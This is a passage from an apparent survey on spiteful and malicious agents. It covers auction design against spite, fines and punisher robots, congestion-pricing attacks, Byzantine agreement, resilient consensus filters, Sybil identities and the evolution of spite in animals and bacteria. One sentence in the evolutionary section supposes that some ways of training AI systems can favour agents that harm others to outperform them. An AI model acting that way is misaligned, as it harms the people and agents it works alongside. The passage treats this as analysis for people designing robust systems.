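Brandt and colleagues show that the second-price auction earns more than the first-price auction whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1. Publishing the bidders' values narrows the gap, since it lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones. A seller can also design an auction to exploit spite. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, derive the auction that maximises revenue, which sometimes subsidises losers when another bidder wins the item.

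### When spite destroys value

The item can go to the wrong bidder when some bidders are more spiteful than others. Suppose a bidder with α = 0.25 faces a selfish rival in a second-price auction. The selfish rival still does best to bid its true value, and the spiteful bidder's best reply is to bid (1 − α)v + α, where v is its own value. With a value of 0.4 it bids 0.55, compared with 0.52 against an equally spiteful opponent. If the rival's value is 0.5, the spiteful bidder wins and pays 0.5, and the item goes to a bidder who values it 0.1 less than the rival does.

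Averaged over all possible values, the selfish bidder's profit falls from 0.167 to 0.094. The spiteful bidder loses only 0.010 compared with bidding truthfully, so its rival loses 7 units of profit for each unit it loses itself. The seller collects everything the rival loses, so total welfare falls only by the spiteful bidder's own loss.

Sharma and Sandholm find that in both first-price and second-price auctions, the more spiteful bidder acts as if it were more spiteful than it is, and the less spiteful bidder acts as if it were less spiteful than it is. They also calculate that a first-price auction can earn more than a second-price one when the difference in spite is large. This result is less secure than the first, because the bidding rules behind it can't be a full equilibrium. In one of their first-price examples, the more spiteful bidder bids 0.53 although its opponent never bids more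 than 0.51 under the same rules, so the more spiteful bidder could bid less, pay less and still be certain to win.

Spite can do far more damage in markets where both sides have to offer something. Lombardi and Tonin (2018), in *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents*, study traders who each hold one of two goods and decide how much of it to put on the market. Anything a trader offers improves the terms for the other side, which a spiteful trader dislikes. In one example, the two traders on one side have a spite weight of 0.5 towards each of the two on the other, and nobody trades in the only equilibrium, even though trade would bring large gains. This effect depends on market power. Earlier work cited by Lombardi and Tonin found that spite makes no difference in a perfectly competitive market, where no trader can affect the terms that others get.

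### Auctions that leave no room for free harm

Aradhye and colleagues set out to find all single-item auctions that are immune to bidders with lexicographic spite. They require honest bidding to be a "spite-free Nash equilibrium", in which no bidder can harm another without lowering its own payoff. They also require that an honest bidder never ends up worse off than if it had not taken part.

Aradhye and colleagues prove that only threshold mechanisms meet both conditions. In a threshold mechanism, the seller puts the bidders in a fixed order, sets a price for each of them in advance, and makes each in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer until someone accepts. Suppose A can buy at 0.6 and, if A refuses, B can buy at 0.5. A cannot change B's price, and can keep the item from B only by buying it. The proof is long, but its central idea is that if the winner's price depended on a loser's bid, the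 loser could raise that price for free.

Two impossibility results follow. An auction is anonymous if it treats all bidders alike. A threshold mechanism can't do this, because it has to offer the item to someone first, so the only anonymous auction that meets the conditions is one that never sells the item. The same is true of efficient auctions, which in this paper are those that never give the item to one bidder when another has bid more. If A is first in line and values the item at 0.7, and B values it at 0.9, A accepts the offer of 0.6 and B never gets a chance to buy. Never selling counts as efficient only because the definition doesn't treat an unsold item as a loss.

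Aradhye and colleagues leave open how much value is lost through immunity with a given number of bidders, but the loss is easy to calculate for two bidders with values between 0 and 1. The most efficient threshold mechanism offers the item to one bidder at 0.5 and, if that bidder refuses, gives it to the other for free. The expected value is 0.625, or 94% of the 0.667 that a second-price auction achieves with honest bidding. The second bidder expects a profit of 0.25 and the first only 0.125, so the mechanism falls further short of equal treatment than of full efficiency. A seller who wants revenue would ask the first bidder for 0.625 and then the second for 0.5, earning 0.39 on average but keeping the item 31% of the time.

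The loss disappears as the number of bidders grows if their values are independent and follow the same distribution. If the seller offers the item to 50 bidders in turn at a price of 0.9, the probability that someone accepts is 99.5%. But unlike a second-price auction, this method requires the seller to know roughly how much bidders value the item before setting the price.

Immunity is harder to achieve with several different items, because a bidder who is indifferent between two items can take the one the next bidder wants. Aradhye and colleagues show that it is possible for identical items when each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The seller can then allocate the units one at a time, each to the highest-ranked bidder who values another unit at or above its fixed price.

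These results require the equilibrium to hold even if each bidder knows all the others' values. This is a strict test, because a losing bidder who doesn't know the winning bid takes a risk by raising its own. Some spectrum auctions come close to this condition, because a late round lets firms already sure of their licences raise the price others pay.

The other assumption is that bidders never pay to do harm. Aradhye and colleagues defend it by arguing that shareholders rarely accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. Without this assumption, even threshold mechanisms are vulnerable. Suppose A values the item at 0.55 and knows that B values it at 0.9. If A accepts the offer of 0.6, it loses 0.05 and deprives B of a profit of 0.4. This is worthwhile for A if its spite weight is above 0.125.

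### Deterrence by punishing agents

When a designer can't remove the opportunity to do harm, it can try to deter harm by punishing it. Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a warehouse shared by robots from several designers. A rule requires robots to put tools back, but a new designer programs its robot to ignore the rule to save time. The original designer responds by building some of its own robots to punish offenders. The punishment is hardwired and everyone knows about it, so if it is severe enough, nobody breaks the rule and the punishers never have to act.

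In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that breaks the rule against a rule-keeper gets 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. A punisher responds by breaking the rule too, which leaves the offender with −5, a loss of 7. Since agents meet at random, breaking the rule lowers an agent's expected payoff if there are more than 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary rule-keepers, or about 53% of the two groups combined. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the most effective punisher plays as if its only goal were to minimise the offender's payoff.

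A well-chosen rule reduces the number of punishers needed. In a variant of the game, two agents who cooperate get 0 each. If a rule instead requires one agent in each pair to exploit the other, one gets 10 and the other −10, so the total is the same. If the roles are random, everyone also gets the same average payoff. But agents gain less by disobeying this rule, because the exploiter already has its best payoff and the other agent can only improve from −10 to −5. Under Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, punishers then have to make up a third of the other agents instead of two-thirds.

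All of this assumes that potential offenders care only about their own payoffs. In the original game, an offender with spite weight α also values the rule-keeper's fall from 2 to −10, so its gain from that encounter is 8 + 12α. When it meets a punisher, the punisher's payoff falls from 2 to −5, so the offender's net loss is 7 − 7α. The required share of punishers rises from 53% to 68% for α = 0.25 and to 80% for α = 0.5. At α = 1, no share of punishers is enough, because the punisher loses as much as the offender and the offender gives both losses equal weight.

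### Why fines fail against pure malice

A fine doesn't have this defect, because it hurts only the offender. In the earlier example, agent A can give up 1 unit to destroy 5 of B's. With a fine F, a spiteful A refrains if 1 + F is greater than 5α, so the fine must be just over 1.5 when α = 0.5 and just over 49 when α = 10. If the designer catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large. Any expected fine above zero would stop an agent with lexicographic spite from doing harm that otherwise involves no loss to itself.

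So whatever A's spite weight, a large enough fine deters A, provided that A can pay it. No fine deters a malicious A, whose utility is the negative of B's payoff, because the fine F doesn't appear in that utility. Collecting a fine can still help by taking away money that A would have spent on further attacks.

A malicious agent responds to threats that would make its victims better off. If the designer gives victim B 6 units whenever attacker A destroys 5 of B's units, an attack leaves B 1 unit better off, so A does better to leave B alone. This works only for losses that the designer can measure and compensate, and it gives B a reason to provoke or invent attacks.

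### Making attackers pay for a shared resource

Prices can also limit the damage without anyone identifying the attacker. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Adversarial Timeline Competition in Online Social Networks*, consider advertisers who pay for space in users' feeds. An established company may buy space just to push its rivals out of sight. Each advertiser gets a share of attention equal to its share of total payments. Network engineers call this rule the Kelly mechanism and have studied it as a way to divide bandwidth.

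The attacker minimises θ times the other users' total utility plus its own payment, so θ is the most it would pay to destroy one unit of their utility. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that, without an attacker, selfish users always achieve at least 3/4 of the highest possible total utility. With an attacker and an unlimited number of users, the guarantee becomes the smaller of 3/4 and 1/(1 + θ), so an attacker with θ below 1/3 doesn't lower it. Xu and colleagues credit this result to *How well can congestion pricing neutralize denial of service attacks?* (Vulimiri, Agha and colleagues, 2012).

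The worst case for larger θ is a single user with no serious competitors. If the whole resource is worth 1 to this user and θ = 1, the user and the attacker each pay 0.25 and get half, which leaves the user with a profit of 0.25. Competition among ordinary users gives some protection, because it already makes the resource expensive. With five users who value it equally, an attacker with θ of 0.8 or less stays out, and one with θ = 1 reduces their total utility only from 1 to 0.83. Several attackers are no worse than one, since the others rely on the attacker with the highest θ and pay nothing themselves.

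Raising the price per message for everyone doesn't help against an attacker. Xu and colleagues show that, when utility is proportional to attention, doubling the price makes everyone, including the attacker, send half as many messages, so their shares and the operator's revenue stay the same. The operator also has little reason to intervene, because an attack never lowers its revenue. With five equal users and θ = 3, the users' total utility falls to 0.31, while the operator earns 17% more than it would without the attacker.

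The guarantee of 1/(1 + θ) shrinks towards zero as θ grows, and θ is infinite for a purely malicious attacker, so only the attacker's budget limits the damage. Vulimiri and colleagues therefore calculate the most harm that attackers with given resources can do to a network that charges for congestion. They prove that such charges withstand attacks better than fair queueing, which divides capacity equally among senders. If an attacker has enough money to outbid everyone else, a designer needs protocols that work without incentives.

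## Protocols that tolerate a bounded number of harmful agents

A protocol is a set of rules for what each agent sends and how it acts on what it receives. Engineers can design protocols that work whatever the harmful agents do, as long as the number of those agents stays within an assumed limit. These protocols don't depend on the harmful agents' motives or budgets.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, who are camped around a city and communicate by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants processors that must work from the same reading.

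Three generals can't meet these requirements if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two cases apart, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

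In general, withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Suppose six generals could withstand two traitors. Three generals could then each simulate two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two simulated generals, so the three could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

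Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, are enough for the loyal ones to agree despite one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of its own order and the two reported to it. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions of the order and one false one, so it follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three orders to compare and make the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to cross-check what they pass on, and the number of messages increases from 9 for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

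Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order, because it would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them, and both then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, as long as they can send messages to each other directly or through other loyal generals.

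Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues also want to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a "bad plan", but they don't define what makes a plan bad. They suggest that the generals share their opinions through the protocol and take a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case, they argue, neither option is bad.

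This argument works only if the generals have similar stakes. Suppose three of five loyal generals would each gain 10 units from an attack and the other two would each lose 1. Two traitors who vote to retreat turn a 3–2 majority for attacking into a 4–3 majority for retreating. The generals all agree to retreat, and the loyal ones forgo a net gain of 28 units.

### Averaging with unreliable neighbours

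Some groups need to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a direction of travel. A common method is for each node in a network to repeatedly replace its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. But a single node that never changes its value can draw all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a filter that limits this influence. Each node assumes that at most F of its neighbours are misbehaving and follows three steps:

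1. It sorts the values it receives.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

Suppose a node with value 10 receives 8, 9, 12 and 100 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it discards 8 and 100 and updates its value to (9 + 10 + 12)/3 = 10.33. Averaging all five values would have given 27.8. The 8 may well have come from an honest neighbour, but the node doesn't need to identify which neighbours are sending false values.

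The filter keeps honest nodes within the range of values they started with. If a value above every honest value survived the filter, the node would have discarded F other values at least as high. It would then have at least F + 1 misbehaving neighbours, which contradicts the assumption that it has at most F.

The filter can also stop honest nodes from agreeing. For example, eight honest nodes form two groups of four, and each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. One group starts at 0, the other at 10, and F = 2. Every node discards both values from the other group, so no node ever changes its value. This happens even though the network is well connected, since an attacker would have to remove five nodes to split it.

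LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduce a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside its own group. With r = F + 1, at least one outside value gets past that node's filter. This is enough if every node is honest, but the nodes that link the groups might be harmful. The full condition is that, for any two such groups, either every node in one of them has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 nodes across the two groups do.

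LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient if at most F nodes misbehave and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. They call such nodes "malicious", a much narrower meaning than the word has in game theory. They reserve "Byzantine" for nodes that can also send different values to different neighbours.

A network of three nodes that all hear one another shows the difference. Honest node A starts at 0, honest node B starts at 10, C is a liar and F = 1. If C has to tell both the same thing, A and B will converge. But if C can tell A "0" and B "10", A discards B's value, B discards A's, and neither changes its value. When every node hears every other, the conditions require at least 2F + 1 nodes if each liar has to tell everyone the same thing, and at least 3F + 1 if it can tell them different things, which is the same threshold as in the generals problem.

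Even when the filter works, a liar can influence the value the honest nodes agree on. If C always reports 7, A and B converge on 7, and C can bring them to any other value between 0 and 10 in the same way. Suppose each honest node's loss is the squared distance between its starting value and the agreed one. Their total loss is 50 if they agree on 5 and 100 if they agree on 10. The filter therefore protects sensors with similar readings well, but it protects agents who want very different things less well.

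LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network is robust enough, and a network with just 14 nodes has about 2.4 million pairs of groups to check. It's easier to start with a small robust network and add nodes that each take input from at least 2F + 1 existing nodes. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks that achieve the highest possible robustness with few links.

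Other recent work tries to relax the requirements on network robustness or attacker behaviour. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) presents an algorithm that guarantees consensus among some of the honest followers when the network isn't robust enough for all of them to agree. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) relaxes earlier restrictions on how the attackers may behave, but leaves reducing the robustness requirement to future work.

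The main alternative to filtering is to find the harmful agents and cut them off. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) explains that this requires every agent to have a detector, for example one based on reputation. The remaining agents must also stay connected after the harmful ones are removed. Filtering needs no detectors, but it requires stricter conditions on the network's links, and the harmful agents stay in the network, where they can keep trying to disrupt it.

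### When the other agents are selfish

These protocols assume that everyone except the harmful agents follows the rules. Eliaz (2002) points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* that engineers can program a processor to do this, but people need a reason to.

Eliaz considers a planner who wants to choose an outcome based on what n agents prefer, although up to k of them may behave unpredictably. These "faulty" agents may be making mistakes or trying to make the planner fail. In Eliaz's equilibrium, each non-faulty agent does best by playing its equilibrium strategy, whoever the faulty agents are and whatever they do. If k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

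The planner also needs the outcome to remain acceptable when up to k agents deviate. Eliaz proves that this is possible for a broad class of decision rules if the number of agents, n, is at least three and k is less than n/2 − 1. Ten agents can therefore include three faulty ones. The faulty agents can't form a majority even if one opportunist joins them. The result protects the planner's decision rule, so it protects the agents' welfare only as far as that rule does. It also assumes that the agents know one another's preferences. *Safe Implementation* (2023) lists Eliaz's paper among the few in the field that consider what happens when agents don't play as predicted.

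*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) addresses the same problem in computer networks whose members have different owners. If every departure from the protocol counts as Byzantine, and every user would like to break the rules to save disk space, then all the users may be Byzantine and no protocol can work. The BAR model therefore has three types of agent: Byzantine agents, altruistic agents who follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, and rational agents who depart from it only when that benefits them.

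Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which users store backups of one another's files. It protects the data of all non-Byzantine users, even if they are all selfish, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n users are Byzantine. A dormitory with 500 users could therefore tolerate up to 166 Byzantine users. If a user signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove the misbehaviour. Silence is harder to punish, because nobody can prove to a third party that a message never arrived. Users therefore refuse to serve anyone who owes them a message, and they impose extra work on those who reply late.

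These penalties deter selfish users from breaking the rules. The service relies on spare copies to protect against Byzantine users, who may not care about penalties. In a test, it backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, so that the data would survive the failure of any three.

### Protecting payoffs as well as agreement

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines two kinds of protection. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. It is t-immune if no group of up to t agents, whatever they do, can make anyone outside the group worse off.

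*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives an example of an equilibrium that resists coalitions but doesn't protect agents from a harmful one. Ten agents get 2 units each if they all stay at a bargaining table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 unit each and those who stay get nothing. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a single agent that leaves gives up 1 unit and reduces the others' total payoff by 18. An agent with a spite weight of only 0.06 would leave.

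A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines both properties. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) states that coalitions of up to k agents must have nothing to gain, whatever up to t others do. Immunity is a much stronger guarantee than agreement because it rules out any loss to the remaining agents, but many situations don't allow it. For example, if A can destroy 5 of B's units, B has no immunity while it still has those units.

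Abraham and colleagues apply these ideas to a group whose members each hold one share of a secret, such as a password, and need all the shares to reconstruct it. A selfish member might collect the others' shares and withhold its own so that only it learns the secret. In their protocol, the members exchange disguised shares over several rounds, only some of which reveal the secret. Nobody knows in advance which rounds will reveal it, and the exchange ends if anyone withholds a share.

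Suppose learning the secret is worth 6 to a member if everyone learns it and 10 if nobody else does. A member gains by withholding its share only if the chance that the current round is real is above 0.6. If the designer sets that chance at 0.5, even a coalition of all but one of the members has no reason to cheat. But a malicious member can still withhold its share, and then nobody learns the secret.

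To withstand such a member, the group needs spare shares and therefore more members. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives the general thresholds for replacing a trusted mediator with messages among the agents. The table shows the smallest group that meets each threshold.

| Available tools | Condition | k = 1, t = 1 | k = 3, t = 1 | k = 1, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 | 13 | 13 |
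| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Cryptography and a public register of keys | n > k + t | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With cryptography alone, the required group size grows by three for each unpredictable agent and by only one for each member of a selfish coalition. The cryptographic versions are approximate because there is always a small chance that someone breaks the cryptography.

### Designing the network around liars

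A designer who can't choose the agents may still be able to choose the links between them. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies a variant of the computer-virus game in which nodes benefit from being connected and an attacker chooses where the infection starts. As in Moscibroda and colleagues' game, Byzantine nodes only pretend to have protection. The attacker knows which nodes are Byzantine, but the designer doesn't and plans for the worst case.

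Suppose there are 12 nodes, protection costs 5 per node, and a connected group is worth the square of its size. If all the nodes are trustworthy, the designer can protect a single hub and link the other 11 to it. The attacker can then remove only one outer node, which leaves a value of 11² − 5 = 116. But if one node is Byzantine and that node is the hub, an attack destroys the whole network.

The best design is then a core of six protected nodes, all linked to one another, each with one unprotected node attached. At worst, the attacker destroys a fake core node and the node attached to it, leaving a value of 10² − 30 = 70. Protecting all 12 nodes would leave 61, and splitting the network into two unprotected halves would leave 36. A single untrustworthy node therefore reduces the value that the designer can guarantee from 116 to 70.

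Selfish nodes that decide for themselves may buy too much protection or too little. Moscibroda and colleagues found that fear of liars can encourage nodes to buy protection. In this model it can also discourage them, because a node may doubt that enough of the network would survive to make protection worthwhile. Even so, *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* proves that with a design of this kind the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the network grows, because core nodes are so exposed to attack that they prefer to pay for protection. The proof assumes a fixed number of Byzantine nodes, so it doesn't cover a growing network in which, say, 10% of the nodes are always Byzantine.

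### Who counts as one agent

All of these guarantees except agreement with signatures depend on a limit on the number of harmful agents, which is hard to justify if harmful motives are weak but widespread. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a rational agent follows the protocol whenever it has nothing to gain by deviating. An agent with lexicographic spite would use exactly these occasions to do harm, so it has to count as Byzantine. If most users are like this, the service has far more Byzantine users than it can tolerate, even though none of them would give up any of their own payoff to hurt the others. Eliaz's equilibrium and k-resilience have the same weakness, because they only ensure that agents don't gain by deviating.

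Limits on the number of harmful agents also fail if one party can create many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Aiyer and colleagues intended their backup service for groups such as 30 co-workers, of whom 9 could be Byzantine. If one harmful co-worker registers 14 identities, the service appears to have 43 users but can tolerate only 13 Byzantine ones, so that person can break the guarantee alone. The averaging filter is even easier to defeat. If the node at 10 receives 100 from two identities instead of one, it discards only one of the two values and moves to 32.75.

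Signatures alone don't protect a vote against false identities, because each false identity can have a valid signature. The loyal generals would still agree on what each identity said, but whoever controlled most of the identities would win the vote. Aiyer and colleagues avoid this by having a trusted authority decide who can join and by tying each identity to a real person or organisation. They don't claim to protect networks that anyone can join.

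Without such an authority, a designer can make identities expensive. At 100 units per identity, breaking the co-workers' service would cost 1,400 units. This deters an attacker who values the damage at less than that, but protection against a purely malicious attacker again depends on the attacker's budget.

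## Evolutionary models of spite and destruction

The results so far take harmful agents as given. Evolutionary models let the mix of agents change. Strategies that earn more than the rest spread through reproduction or imitation, and strategies that earn less die out. A trait that makes an agent lower its own payoff to hurt others ought then to disappear. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal might ever harm itself to harm another more, or whether the harm animals do is always a by-product of the struggle to survive.

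### How costly harm can spread

Hamilton argued that selection can favour costly harm if the victims are less closely related to the actor than the average member of the population. Apart from the targeted harm described earlier, this can happen in very small populations even if animals can't recognise their relatives. The actor is perfectly related to itself, which raises the population's average and leaves everyone else below it. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, the actor's relatedness to each of the others is −1/(N − 1).

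Destroying a rival's food can raise an agent's share of the next generation if the group is small enough. Suppose that five agents have 10 units of food each, and that an agent's share of the food determines its share of the next generation. If A gives up 1 unit to destroy 5 of B's, A has 9 of the remaining 44 units, and its share rises from 20% to 20.5%. In a group of six, A's share would stay at one-sixth, and in a group of ten, it would fall from 10% to 9.6%. *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019) gives the general condition for the actor's share to rise, which is that the group size N must be less than b/c + 1, where c is the actor's loss and b is the victim's.

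Patel and colleagues object that biologists should classify this act as selfish rather than spiteful, because A can expect slightly more surviving offspring in the group of five than before. They make the same point about "super-territories", territories larger than an animal needs, which earlier theorists had explained as a spiteful way to keep others from resources. In the reanalysis by Patel and colleagues, the animal gains because its own offspring face less competition, and it gains most in small populations, where more of that benefit goes to its own family.

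Both ways of counting predict the same traits, so the dispute is mainly about the label. A does better in relative terms, even though the group's food falls from 50 units to 44. Any process that rewards agents for outperforming one another, including some ways of training AI systems, can favour harm for the same reason.

*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* challenges the claim that true spite must be targeted. In its model, individuals give up some of their own fitness to damage the environment of later generations, regardless of who will live in it. The trait can evolve even when local populations have 50 members. Relatedness in this model declines with distance, so where and when the damage occurs may be enough to make it fall on less related individuals, whereas Patel and colleagues expect the actor to pick them out.

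### Small populations, extinction and outsiders

If a population's size is fixed, one family's loss of offspring is always another's gain, so spite can't lower the total. Hamilton doubted that spite would matter in populations whose size can change. He thought a strongly spiteful mutation would probably drive a small population extinct.

Smead and Forber tested this with simulations. An individual's chance of reproducing is 0.1 plus its average payoff, which is b + c if everyone is social and zero if everyone is spiteful. Its chance of dying is the population size divided by the environment's carrying capacity. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.01, spite has the advantage in populations of up to 70. If the carrying capacity is 200, births and deaths balance at about 162 individuals when all are social but at only 20 when all are spiteful. A spiteful population therefore stays small enough for spite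 to keep its advantage, while a social population can grow too large for spite to have one.

With a carrying capacity of 100, a spiteful population would stabilise at about 10 individuals, and a short run of bad luck could drive it extinct. In the simulations, extinction was a serious threat at capacities of 50 and 100. Spite did best at 200, and social behaviour prevailed at 400. Hamilton's worry was therefore justified for very small populations, but spite can persist for a long time at intermediate sizes.

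Harming others is a much more successful strategy when agents harm only those who behave differently. Smead and Forber added a conditionally spiteful type that harms everyone except its own kind, and at first assumed that it could recognise its own kind perfectly. With b = 0.7 and costs of up to 0.05, it dominated at least 89% of the simulated populations. Even with b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, where indiscriminate spite has an advantage only in groups of three or fewer, it dominated about 80% of populations with a carrying capacity of 400. Once every agent is of this type, nobody harms anybody and the population is as well off as a purely social one, until an agent of another type arrives.

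Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, so Smead and Forber also let agents send one of two signals before acting, and any type could send either signal. Conditionally spiteful agents still made up 42% of the population on average when the cost of harm was 0.1, and 62% when it was 0.05. Indiscriminately spiteful agents almost vanished at both costs. Smead and Forber suggest that punishment may have originated in conditional spite.

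Raising the rewards of cooperation can make spite more likely. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) examines a result that Forber and Smead published in 2014. In their game, a prosocial agent gives its partner a payoff of *b*, while a spiteful agent gives up *a* of its own payoff to leave its partner with only 1. In a population of *N* agents, selection favours spite if *b* exceeds *a*(*N* − 1) + 1, which is 10.9 for *a* = 0.1 and *N* = 100. When *b* is larger, a spiteful agent deprives its partner of more while giving up the same amount. Even below the threshold, a larger *b* makes this sacrifice smaller relative to total payoffs, so chance has more influence on which type takes over.

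Heydon shows that selection favours spite less readily if two spiteful agents also hurt themselves when they meet, for instance by fighting. If each loses an extra unit in such a meeting, and 20 agents in the population of 100 are spiteful, b must exceed 29.9 for selection to favour them. But a single spiteful agent never meets another, so the threshold for the first one to appear is still 10.9.

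Spite can also spread when agents choose their own partners. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, each of 50 simulated agents picks another to visit in every round and gradually returns more often to those it did well with. All agents learn to visit social agents, so spiteful agents get few visitors and rarely suffer from spite, while social agents receive visits from both types. Agents that compare average payoffs per encounter may therefore see the spiteful ones doing better and copy them. In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can take over the population if the harm it does is more than three times the payoff it gives up to do it.

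Whether spite survives depends heavily on which payoffs the agents compare. When they copied agents with high total payoffs instead of high averages, spite rapidly died out, because spiteful agents take part in fewer encounters, which lowers their totals but not their averages.

### Bacteria that die to release toxins

Clear biological examples of spite are hard to find. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes them as "extraordinarily rare", partly because researchers can seldom rule out that the actor benefits later. *Spite* lists behaviours that zoologists had described as spiteful but that probably help the actor reproduce, including one in western gulls.

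Bacterial toxins are a stronger case, because the cell that releases them may die, leaving it no chance to benefit later. Some strains of *Escherichia coli* make toxins called colicins that kill related bacteria, and a cell releases them by bursting. Its surviving clonemates, which carry the same genes, then have fewer competitors.

Bacterial cells that burst to release toxins are easiest to explain if only a few die to benefit the rest. Granato and Foster (2020), in *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, used fluorescent markers to distinguish cells that had burst by their own mechanism from cells that a competitor's toxin had killed. When they added a DNA-damaging toxin from another strain, about 85% of the cells burst and released their own toxins.

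Researchers disagree about what to call toxin production that kills the producing cell. *Evolutionary Stabilization of Cooperative Toxin Production through a Bacterium-Plasmid-Phage Interplay* treats it as altruism towards clonemates, while others treat it as spite towards competitors. Both descriptions fit, because the toxin harms the cell's competitors and thereby helps its relatives.

The theory also predicts, according to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, that bacteria should make the most toxin when the strains in an infection are moderately related. A cell with hardly any relatives nearby has too few to benefit from its sacrifice, while a cell surrounded almost entirely by relatives has too few competitors to kill. The infected host may gain from the conflict. In experiments the review describes, fewer hosts died when infected with several toxin-producing strains than with only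 one.

### The joker model

Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, study destruction that isn't aimed at anyone. They add a third type of agent to the public goods game, a standard model of free riding. Agents meet in random groups of n. Each cooperator pays 1 to create r units of a public good, and defectors pay nothing but take a share. Each joker destroys d units and takes no share. With m cooperators, j jokers and S agents who aren't jokers, the payoffs are

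defector = (r·m − d·j)/S

cooperator = (r·m − d·j)/S − 1

joker = 0

The value of r lies between 1 and n. A cooperator therefore creates more than it contributes, but in a group without jokers its own share of what it creates is less than its contribution.

For example, a group might have two cooperators, two defectors and one joker, with r = 3 and d = 0.4. The cooperators create 6 units, the joker destroys 0.4, and the other four agents share the remaining 5.6. Each defector gets 1.4 and each cooperator 0.4, so the group's total payoff is 3.6. If the joker were a defector instead, each defector would get 1.2 and each cooperator 0.2, and the group's total payoff would be 4.0.

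Counting only the other four agents reverses the comparison. They get 3.6 in total alongside the joker but only 2.8 alongside a third defector, because the joker destroys 0.4 units of their payoff, whereas a defector would take 1.2 units for itself. Free riding can therefore harm others more than sabotage does.

Arenas and colleagues test which types can spread by adding a single newcomer to a population of one other type. The newcomer spreads if it earns more than the residents. The table gives the results for a large population with the same values of n, r and d.

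| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer's payoff | Residents' payoff | Newcomer spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | 2.4 | About 2 | Yes |
| Joker | Defectors | 0 | Just below 0 | Yes |
| Cooperator | Jokers | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Cooperator | Defectors | −0.4 | About 0 | No |
| Joker | Cooperators | 0 | About 2 | No |
| Defector | Jokers | −1.6 | 0 | No |

The population therefore cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Defectors exploit cooperators until there is no public good left. Jokers then replace defectors, because jokers earn zero while the damage pushes defectors below zero. Cooperators then replace jokers, because even a lone cooperator produces enough to offset its own contribution and the damage.

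The last step is the critical one. A cooperator among n − 1 jokers creates r units, loses (n − 1)d of them and pays 1, so it earns more than the jokers' zero only if

r > 1 + (n − 1)d

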